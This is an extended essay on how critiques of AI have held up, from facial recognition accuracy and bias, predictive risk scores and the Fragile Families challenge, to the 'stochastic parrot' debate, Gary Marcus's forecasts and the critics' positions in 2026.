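If only one of the million were on the list, about four alerts in five would be wrong even at the lowest rate. Something similar happened to the British Transport Police, whose cameras at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force's false alert rate was still slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's. Small samples can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts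 without an error, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Even at the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many scans would produce fewer than one false alert on average.

By the campaign's own measure, the 2018 claim no longer holds in London. If each of the 962 arrests that followed the cameras' use in 2024–25 began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. But false alerts increase with the number of faces scanned, and at the same rate per face, cameras that scanned three million people a day would wrongly flag ten a day, or about 3,650 a year. A camera wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024, and he described being stopped as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

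### How long an argument from error lasts

NIST's tests show when the accuracy argument weakened. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a June 2018 repeat of a test that NIST first ran in October 2013. Each program searched for people in a database of 1.6 million police mugshots. NIST set the match threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people absent from the database would return a false match. At that threshold, the best program of 2013 missed 9.7% of the people who were in the database, and the best of 2018 missed 1.6%.

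If the error falls by the same proportion every year, its halving time H follows from the two error rates, e₀ and e₁, and the 4.67 years between them:

H = 4.67 × ln 2 / ln(e₀ / e₁) = 4.67 × 0.693 / ln(9.7 / 1.6) ≈ 1.8 years

Imagine a campaigner who said in October 2013 that software which misses more than one person in a hundred has no place in police work. The argument expires when the error reaches 1%:

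time to expiry = H × log₂(9.7 / 1) ≈ 1.8 × 3.3 ≈ 5.9 years

That is about September 2019. A campaigner who had set the limit at one in a thousand would have had until late summer 2025.

ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC's miss rate, at the same limit on false matches, as 0.15%, which is also what the formula predicts for that month. Some of this agreement is luck. ID Tech does not give the size of the database, and NIST (2021) had meanwhile removed unsuitable test pictures, such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, which lowered every program's error.

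The formula would also have misled anyone who used it in 2013. NEC cut its misses by only about 30% between 2010 and 2013, a halving time of nearly six years. At that rate, the one-in-a-hundred argument would hold until the 2030s. Then developers replaced their old methods with deep neural networks. A campaigner could reasonably have expected in 2013 that the software would stay poor for a long time, but not by the end of 2018, when NIST's report was in print.

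Mugshots are easy to match, and larger databases are harder to search accurately. With 12 million people to search, the best program of 2018 still missed 10.7% under the same strict limit. Accuracy has continued to improve. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, reported that its errors in NIST's border-visa test were more than 40% below those of its 2025 entry, though it gave no absolute rates.

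### Bias after the improvement

Halving times describe the best software on the market, but the police may be using older software. In December 2025 the British government published a test of the program that every police force uses to search about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the program finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" it wrongly includes some groups more often. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at one lower setting the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. Seven years after *Gender Shades*, the rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias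 report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version tested dated from 2020, and its maker had released several updates since.

A face recognition program scores how alike two faces are, and the operator chooses the score above which it reports a match. Police raised this threshold to reduce the bias, but the share of searches that yielded a possible suspect fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained and got the change reversed, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. The department also relies on trained staff to check every match, although Grother and colleagues warned that human review is also prone to error.

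The threshold matters for live cameras too. Mansfield found no statistically significant differences in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, and no false alerts at all at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, the system falsely flagged Black volunteers more often than white or Asian ones. The Metropolitan Police says it never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

Yet eight of the force's ten false alerts in 2024–25 concerned Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept. Even if half of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, nearly twice the share in any London borough, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. The imbalance may come from the watchlist rather than the software, because a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble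 someone on a list with many Black faces.

Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that in 2026 the laboratory tested live software from another supplier, Corsight, and found no significant differences between groups at two of three settings. Essex Police (2026) described an unexpected imbalance in its system, which two studies found was better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than any other group. A Cambridge study judged the difference significant, but the laboratory did not. The force took this as an answer to the national concern about misidentification, but it also means that wanted Black men are more likely to be caught than wanted white men.

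### Critics who feared accurate software

Some critics had objected early on to demands for greater accuracy. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein wrote an essay against including Black people in face recognition. He argued that the police would use the software on Black people, so he did not want it to recognise their faces more reliably.

In August 2018 Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, called for a ban on face recognition. They argued that people cannot avoid showing their faces in public, that governments already hold named photographs of most adults, and that the cameras are already installed. They expected that milder rules would only make the technology familiar, and that its uses would then spread. A year later Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, compared face recognition to plutonium because he considered it too dangerous for all but a few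 tightly controlled uses. He thought that software that sorts people by facial measurements revives old habits of ranking them by race, whether or not it sorts them correctly.

Stark's argument, like the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, does not depend on how well the software works. Hassein's argument and Selinger and Hartzog's grow stronger as the software improves. Hassein, Selinger and Hartzog judged the direction of the technology better than the campaigners who called it useless, and a case of what they feared soon emerged. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out and track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Nothing on that scale has happened in Britain. The Metropolitan Police deletes the face data of people who trigger no alert, but it could change this policy without making the cameras any more accurate.

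Big Brother Watch had made both kinds of argument in 2018. It warned in its report that the cameras would turn people into "walking ID cards" and keep them away from demonstrations. The 98% figure made the headlines, and the group later qualified it, writing in *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition” in the UK* (2023) that it was true "at that time". After the laboratory's favourable results, Dadge argued in *Facial recognition policing*, published on a campaign group's website, that accuracy was one issue among many. By 2025 Big Brother Watch's main objection was that the police had scanned three million people without a specific law allowing it.

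Accuracy is now the first argument the police make for face recognition. In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge by Big Brother Watch and Thompson, and ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy complies with human rights law. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, compared 12 false alerts in the previous year with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. He called the campaigners out of step with the public, and cited 80% support among Londoners. The low number of false alerts would have been a weaker reply to a campaign that had never mentioned error rates, although such a campaign might also have got less attention in 2018.

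### The laws that lasted

Campaigners could win a ban by arguing that face recognition was inaccurate, but legislators could then lift it on the condition that the software was accurate. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the state legislature authorised it. A year later the legislature let them use it again, provided that the software found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and its performance varied little between demographic groups. The best program of June 2018 would already have met the 98% threshold. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and allowed it for violent crimes in 2022. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras had a three-year limit and expired at the start of 2023. These restrictions were eased or allowed to lapse partly because the software had improved, but also because murders had risen sharply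 across the United States and the politics of policing had changed since the summer of 2020.

Laws about consent and the limits of police power have lasted better. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Legislators reduced the damages in 2024 but kept the rule. Maine's 2021 law forbids most government use of face recognition and lets police request a search only when investigating serious crimes. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. These laws apply however accurate the software becomes, though a legislature could still repeal them.

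British courts have ruled both for and against police use of face recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because its policy left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where, and partly because the force had never checked its software for bias. Police fixed the second problem by commissioning a test. Fixing the first required a tighter policy, and in 2026 the High Court found London's policy tight enough. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics (Figueiredo, 2025).

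### Scores that predict what people will do

In a lecture at MIT in November 2019, Narayanan explained why face recognition would improve while many other products, which he called "AI snake oil", would not. He counted face recognition among the fields of real and rapid progress because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and developers can check the answer millions of times. He said that its accuracy was the source of the ethical problem. Grading essays and detecting hate speech were harder, because people disagree about the right answer. He thought that software that supposedly predicts who will reoffend, do well in a job or become a terrorist was fundamentally dubious, because those outcomes have not happened yet. He developed the argument with Kapoor in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, a year before the two published "AI as Normal Technology".

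The best-known target was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Two years later Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether it could predict at all. They recruited people online, most of whom presumably knew nothing about criminal justice, and gave each of them seven facts, such as age, sex and previous convictions, about each of 50 real defendants from the same county. The participants' pooled guesses about who would be arrested again within two years were right 67% of the time, while COMPAS, which can draw on 137 facts, was right 65%. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as either.

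In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and again found people about as good as the program. But Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each guess whether it was right. Without that feedback, which judges rarely get, people did worse than the program.

A program can also predict poorly and still do better than the people it replaces. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could prevent up to 25% of crimes by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more of them, or jail up to 42% fewer without increasing crime.

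That result weakens the argument that courts should drop the scores because they predict poorly. Campaigners can answer that a judge must give reasons, which a defendant can appeal against, but that argument is about accountability and does not depend on how accurate the scores are.

### The Fragile Families challenge

The strongest evidence that such predictions have a low ceiling comes from a contest that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and ninth year, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The organisers kept part of the answers secret and scored each team on them:

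R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the team's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the data that the teams could see. Guessing the average for everybody scores about 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four pieces of information scored only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so different methods failed on the same families.

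A standard piece of statistics shows why a better algorithm may not help. Let x be everything the data record about a family, and m(x) the average outcome among families with the same record. Then

average squared error = average of Var(y | x) + average of (m(x) − ŷ)²

A better algorithm can shrink only the second term, the gap between its predictions and the best ones the data allow. The first term is the variation in outcomes among families that look identical in the data. One child gets a devoted teacher at 12, and another's father loses his job when a factory closes. No algorithm can find these events in a survey that ended when the children were nine. When an algorithm compares two photographs of faces, the first term is close to zero, because the pictures nearly always contain enough information to tell whether they show the same person.

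The contest could not measure the two terms separately. Some of the failure may have come from too little data, since 4,000 families are few for learning from 13,000 variables. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, conducted in-depth interviews with 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They concluded that people should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

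More data does help predict some outcomes. In late 2023 Danish and American researchers described life2vec, a model trained on the health and work records of millions of Danes. It predicted who would die within four years with about 78% accuracy, but in a test group where half the people had died. Very few people aged 35 to 65 in the general population die within four years, so most of those the model flagged would survive, for the same reason that most face recognition alerts in a crowd can be false.

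Better prediction would probably require more such records, or even records of people's messages and movements. A campaign for accurate scores might therefore lead to more surveillance, much as the demand for fairer face software led IBM to compile a collection of photos from Flickr.

### Products that do not work

In 2022 Deborah Raji, who had led the second audit of face software, extended the complaint to AI products in general in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, written with Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst. They argued that regulators and ethicists too often assume an AI product does what its seller claims, and debate only whether its use is fair. From news reports of AI failures they identified four kinds of problem. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face. Others are badly engineered, fail when customers use them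 in new conditions, or never had the advertised abilities. Raji and her colleagues proposed treating AI like other products, with consumer protection law, liability and proof that it works before it goes on sale.

Asking sellers for evidence that their products work ages better than claiming that AI cannot do something, because it involves no forecast. Such evidence eventually emerged for NEC's live face recognition, but many sellers of predictions could not provide it. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that one program had made about where and when crimes would happen in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than half of one per cent matched a crime that the police recorded. The weakness of this approach is that a product can meet the standard, so a rule that face recognition must work does little for someone who objects to it in principle.

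Even a fairly accurate score may do no good. For years, Wisconsin has scored schoolchildren on their risk of dropping out. Juan Perdomo and colleagues found in 2023 that the system ranked pupils by risk quite well, but found little sign that it had helped more pupils graduate. Knowing which schools were poor would have been nearly as useful as the scores.

Newer work has not overturned these findings. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports reported that Amsterdam had tried to build a fair program for detecting welfare fraud. The city consulted experts, tested the program for bias and corrected it. In a live pilot, the program showed bias against different groups and did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it. Also in 2025, Salganik and others described a way to turn Dutch population records into written life stories that a large language model can read.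 This method may show how much of the earlier failure was due to limited data. No team is known to have repeated the Fragile Families challenge with 2026 models and scored much higher.

The campaign against predictive scoring has had fewer famous victories than the one against face recognition, and many American courts still use risk scores. Its clearest legal success is in the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban applies however accurate the system is, but it allows software that supports a human assessment based on facts about a crime. How much the ban protects people will depend on how often police forces can truthfully say they used more than a profile.

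## Critics who argued that language models do not understand

From 2020, several critics argued that a language model that learns only from text never learns what the words mean. This claim is much harder to check than whether a risk score predicted an arrest, which anyone with access to court records can do. The critics used it to accuse developers of overselling their products, and sometimes also to predict what the products would never do, but the accusation has held up much better than the predictions.

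### The octopus on the cable

The linguist Emily Bender had made the argument, with a colleague, before she co-wrote *The AI Con*. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), objected to researchers who wrote that their models "understand" or "comprehend". They call any observable piece of language, such as ink on a page or a string of characters, form. Meaning connects form to something outside language, and they write it as a set of pairs:

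M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey. Someone who says "Open the window!" might want fresh air, for example. Understanding an expression means working back from it to the intent. Language models are trained only on E, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of E is enough to work out M.

They illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because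 B used to write that after similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a stick is, so he cannot help, and if A survived she would realise that he was not B.

### The prompts, then and now

Bender and Koller also put A's plea to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. Another was to place the sticks over one's head. They then asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

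This prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. On 28 May, OpenAI's researchers had reported that GPT-3, which learned in the same way from more text, added two-digit numbers correctly every time after seeing a few worked examples. It was right about 80% of the time with three-digit numbers and less than 10% of the time with five-digit numbers. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the original paper's prompts on GPT-3. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

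The same analysis explains why the original test was unfair. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a man shouting about a bear is more likely to be a story than a safety leaflet. A nonsensical continuation therefore didn't prove that GPT-2 lacked the knowledge. Developers have since trained chatbots to answer questions, and current ones handle both prompts as written. In a typical reply about the bear, the advice is to back away slowly without running, hold up the sticks to look bigger, and fight back or play dead depending on the species.

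A park leaflet has the same advice, though, and *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the bear was an illustration, not a test. The octopus lacks B's ability to deal with something new. By that standard, what language models did in 2026 is better evidence than any answer about bears. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no existing text contained. But a proof consists entirely of symbols, whereas A has to do something with actual sticks.

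Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character and had judges chat for five minutes with it and with a person. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites the result against people who still call such models parrots. Bender and Koller could answer that a five-minute test is not very sensitive. That would be a reasonable objection, but if every pass can be dismissed because the test was too easy, their prediction can't be proved wrong.

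### How much meaning there is in text

Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is easier to test than the octopus but has received less attention. It involves a system that has read a vast amount of English and seen a vast number of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They said the system could not answer questions about a photograph, because text by itself contains no information about the things the words refer to.

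Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey experiments that come close to this set-up. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, with "cat" close to "dog" and far from "truck". A vision model does the same with pictures, and its cats are also closer to its dogs than to its trucks. So a computer can look for the pairing π of words with pictures that makes the two patterns agree best:

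choose π to maximise Σ S_text(i, j) × S_image(π(i), π(j))

S measures how similar two items are, and the sum runs over all pairs of items. The method is like labelling the towns on a blank map using a table of the distances between them. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, and in the best case the method got all ten right without a single labelled picture. A classifier built on the same principle correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard test, where guessing would score 10%. It could not have counted the jumping dogs in a photograph, which was one of Bender and Koller's questions. But text evidently contains some of the information that they had said it lacks entirely.

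A model can even learn to track the state of a game board it is never shown. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the position.

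Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked at behaviour instead. They described invented languages to the models without giving examples, using rules that conflicted with the patterns of ordinary text, and collected 50 answers per rule from each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o. At least one set-up clearly followed each rule, although the tasks were hard and some models did badly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics cannot explain this, but they don't claim that the models understand as people do.

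Whether any of this amounts to meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), it depends on whether meaning is only reference, the thing a word picks out, or also what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the way a word presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet in different ways. A model can plausibly learn sense from text. Reference requires what *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes as the right causal relations to things outside language, which the octopus lacks. One could reply that people who had seen cats wrote the text, so there is a causal chain, though a long one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, calls the field "deeply divided" on the question.

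The argument may also be correct but no longer apply. Bender and Koller made exceptions for systems that learn from captioned photographs, from tests that show what a program should output, or from data in which people have marked how texts relate. Developers now train their models on captioned images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, so hardly any widely used chatbot is a "pure LM".

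### From "does not understand" to "cannot do"

To get from the octopus to a forecast, a critic needs an extra premise:

1. A system that learns only from text does not learn meaning.
2. Nothing can do this task reliably without grasping meaning.
3. So the system cannot do this task reliably.

Line 2 is a capability assumption, and it needs separate evidence for each task. Chess programs, for example, beat world champions without understanding what a contest is. Bender and Koller recognised this difficulty. In 2018 researchers had built translation software from unrelated texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if this software became as accurate as ordinary translation software, their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That answer is consistent. But a critic who gives it for every task that models master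 can keep the claim about meaning indefinitely and can no longer use it to predict anything.

Bender and Koller took the step when they wrote about arithmetic and the bear, and Bender took it again in a lecture in November 2024. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she called correct output "just by chance" and compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. She was right if she meant that predicting the next word is not the same as aiming at the truth, but as a statement about accuracy her claim was wrong. The best models of 2024 scored around 90% on multiple-choice exams with four options per question. Someone guessing at a hundred such questions would get about 25 right, and the odds against getting 90 are more than 10⁴⁰ to one.

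Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they infer understanding from a good result. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people readily extended a made-up verb from active to passive sentences even when it had no meaning for them, whereas models generalised quite differently. It also warns that success on tasks involving meaning does not necessarily show that a model knows what words mean. A hospital choosing software does not have to settle that question, but it does have to know how often the software is wrong and whether anyone will notice the errors.

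### What "Stochastic Parrots" claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021). Bender's co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and the two leaders of Google's ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and Margaret Mitchell. Google had asked that the paper be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020; she said she was fired, and Google said she resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later. The dispute made the paper famous, though mostly for the phrase "stochastic parrot". When Bender (2025) listed the paper's concerns in a lecture, she named environmental costs, financial costs, poor data, the reproduction of oppression and the misleading of readers, but did not list a lack of understanding separately.

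The paper's most striking environmental figure was an earlier estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with five tonnes a year for an average person. In April 2021 a team led by Google's David Patterson, which had access to the details, calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. The concern about the trend in energy use was better founded. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) cites an estimate that all data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and attributes the push for ever larger ones to AI. Progress doesn't answer this complaint, because better models attract more users, but it does affect whether people think the electricity is put to good use.

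The paper warned that rising costs would shut out most researchers. Only a few companies can now afford to train the leading models. Studying models has stayed more open than building them. For example, Zimmerman and colleagues at the University of Vermont could include OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, in their study.

The criticism of training data has the best support. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that text from the internet over-represents dominant views, and that developers who collect more than they can document build up a "documentation debt". GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less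 prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, sentenced them to death more often. Larger models were less openly racist but showed more of this hidden prejudice, and training on human feedback did not remove it. On documentation, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Progress can make the problem of misleading fluency both better and worse. The paper described the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of similar incidents. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 gave fewer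 absurd answers than two years earlier, but that its mistakes had become subtler. Readers catch absurd answers at once, but they stop checking when errors are rare and plausible, so total harm may fall more slowly than the error rate.

The passage about parrots has aged worst. It says a language model's text is not grounded in any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind. The Othello experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim about the world. Salvaggio (2026) admires the paper, but in his line-by-line reading, *🎯🦜*, he finds the claim about the reader hardest to accept, because companies use people's ratings to adjust the text to an imagined reader. He does accept that the model has no message of its own to send.

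### Gary Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus made forecasts that did not rely on the octopus thought experiment. On 10 March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and scaling means giving those networks more data and computing power.

| What Marcus wrote in 2022 | What happened by late 2026 | What he replies |
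|---|---|---|
| Scaling may already be close to diminishing returns | METR's time horizon rose from under a minute to as much as 27 hours | Gains from scaling alone did slow; later progress needed other methods |
| Bigger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Models make fewer errors but still invent facts | Nobody has solved the reliability problem |
| Networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules | AI agents write and run code, and proof checkers verify their mathematics | Developers have adopted the hybrid he recommended |

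The title was wrong as a prediction about deep learning. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and the much stronger GPT-4 after a year. The text was more careful and said only that the limits might be near. Marcus found some support in November 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the basic text-prediction stage of training had levelled off. Developers then used trial and error to train models to reason at length before answering. Marcus counts this as a change of method, but it is still deep learning. Any limit therefore applied to one way of training models, and the laboratories got past it within months.

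His point about reliability is stronger. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a job takes 100 steps. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

METR's headline figures measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate few employers would accept in work such as accounting. But errors accumulate over a long task only if nobody catches them. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, and automatic tests let it correct nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from about 37% to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. This helps explain why models have advanced fastest in software and mathematics. Marcus's argument is stronger for work that tests cannot check.

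He can also claim some credit for the idea of hybrid systems. In 2022 he pointed to a contest in the video game NetHack, where a program of hand-written rules had beaten the best neural network by about three to one. Today's agents constantly use conventional software, though not quite in the way he had in mind. He wanted knowledge and logic built into the system, while developers have mostly let large networks learn to use tools made for people. The networks do not always need these tools, either. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, without a proof checker.

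Marcus's article opened with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus replied that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Marcus was right about the jobs, but his critics could add that software may read scans very well long before hospitals reorganise around it.

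### What the critics asked for

The 2021 paper mostly addressed researchers, and its recommendations did not depend on models being bad at anything. It recommended that researchers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before starting a project, document their data, check in advance whether a planned system served the people it would affect, and look for ways to make progress other than building larger models.

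Once chatbots reached the public, the critics turned to governments and institutions. In an interview with the magazine Gulan (2026), Bender asked regulators to protect rights to privacy, a clean environment and union organising, and to provide ways to show that a text or picture is authentic. Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed something like the safety review for new medicines. When other researchers called that spring for a pause in training the most powerful models, Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing. The case for these demands holds whether the companies' products are powerful or faulty.

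A different strategy is to refuse to use AI. In a February 2026 lecture, Bender (2026) urged scholars to resist calls to use it in teaching and research. If the reason for refusing is that chatbots give bad answers, each new model weakens it. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay published the same month by a self-described AI sceptic, offers a better reason while telling fellow sceptics to stop denying that millions of people find the models useful. It argues that students find them useful for avoiding the effort through which they would have learned something. A better model lets them avoid more. A school could challenge this argument by trying to show that its pupils learn more with AI than without, but a higher exam score by the AI would not refute it.

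### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

The demand to resist hype led scientists to challenge the European Commission in 2025. In May its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a speech on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected this in 2026. On 10 November more than 70 scientists asked her in an open letter to retract the claim. The Commission had by then disclosed its sources, and the scientists objected that these included statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, who all had a financial interest in AI. The scientists called the claim marketing rather than science. The Commission is not known to have withdrawn it.

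The letter was right about the sources. Better ones existed, such as the time horizon trend METR had published two months before the speech. Even better sources would not have justified a date, because nobody had defined what approaching human reasoning would mean.

Events in 2026 supported von der Leyen more than her critics. The proofs and software that AI produced that year are hard to describe as nowhere near human reasoning, but models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and their judgement lagged. Reasoning turned out to be several abilities, and models were superhuman at some and poor at others. An executive's self-interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. The events of 2026 would not have counted against the scientists if they had asked only for a definition and a source.

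### The authors in 2026

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Mitchell published a post titled "No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot". The phrase originally described language models, not AI as a whole, and today's products add search engines, code tools and further training to such models. Bender answered what she regards as misconceptions in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". Bender and Mitchell also objected when *In defense of stochastic parrots* described them as AI sceptics.

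Bender's encyclopedia article is the fullest statement of her present view. She argues that "artificial intelligence" is a sales term that does not refer to a coherent technology, and that it lets companies use the appeal of chatbots to sell unrelated products. Much of the article is about power, including the badly paid workers who label data and the officials who use software to avoid responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a minister and decide on public contracts. Bender replies that if the decisions need judgement, the people elected to make them are shirking their duty, an objection that does not depend on how capable the chatbot is.

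Other parts of the argument still depend on what models can do. Bender writes that separate, purpose-built systems handle translation, transcription, game-playing and text generation, and that only the label makes them look like one flexible machine. This was largely true in 2015, but by 2024 GPT-4o could translate, transcribe speech, describe photographs and write essays. She also doubts that benchmark scores show real abilities, since they come from a limited set of questions. That is a fair concern about exams, but it applies less to a new proof that a computer has checked line by line.

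Salvaggio (2026) opens *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* by stating that AI technology is advancing, and argues that critics lose nothing by admitting it. He describes AI agents as flocks of parrots that write software faster than anyone can review it. In one of his examples, a household budget program contains a fixed number that suits the single man who made it but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. When a government agency uses such code to decide on benefits, a retiree may lose a pension through an error that nobody can trace. These harms arise because the software works well enough for people to adopt it.

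Salvaggio had been arguing with the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, who thought the parrot metaphor had led much of the left to consider questions about AI's abilities settled. Salvaggio replied that expert criticism had never depended on the systems being useless. Bender wrote that she had at first not read past his opening sentence. She asked which systems he meant and how he was measuring progress, given the poor state of testing. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio answered that he meant language models that write code, and that their output sometimes gives people what they ask for.

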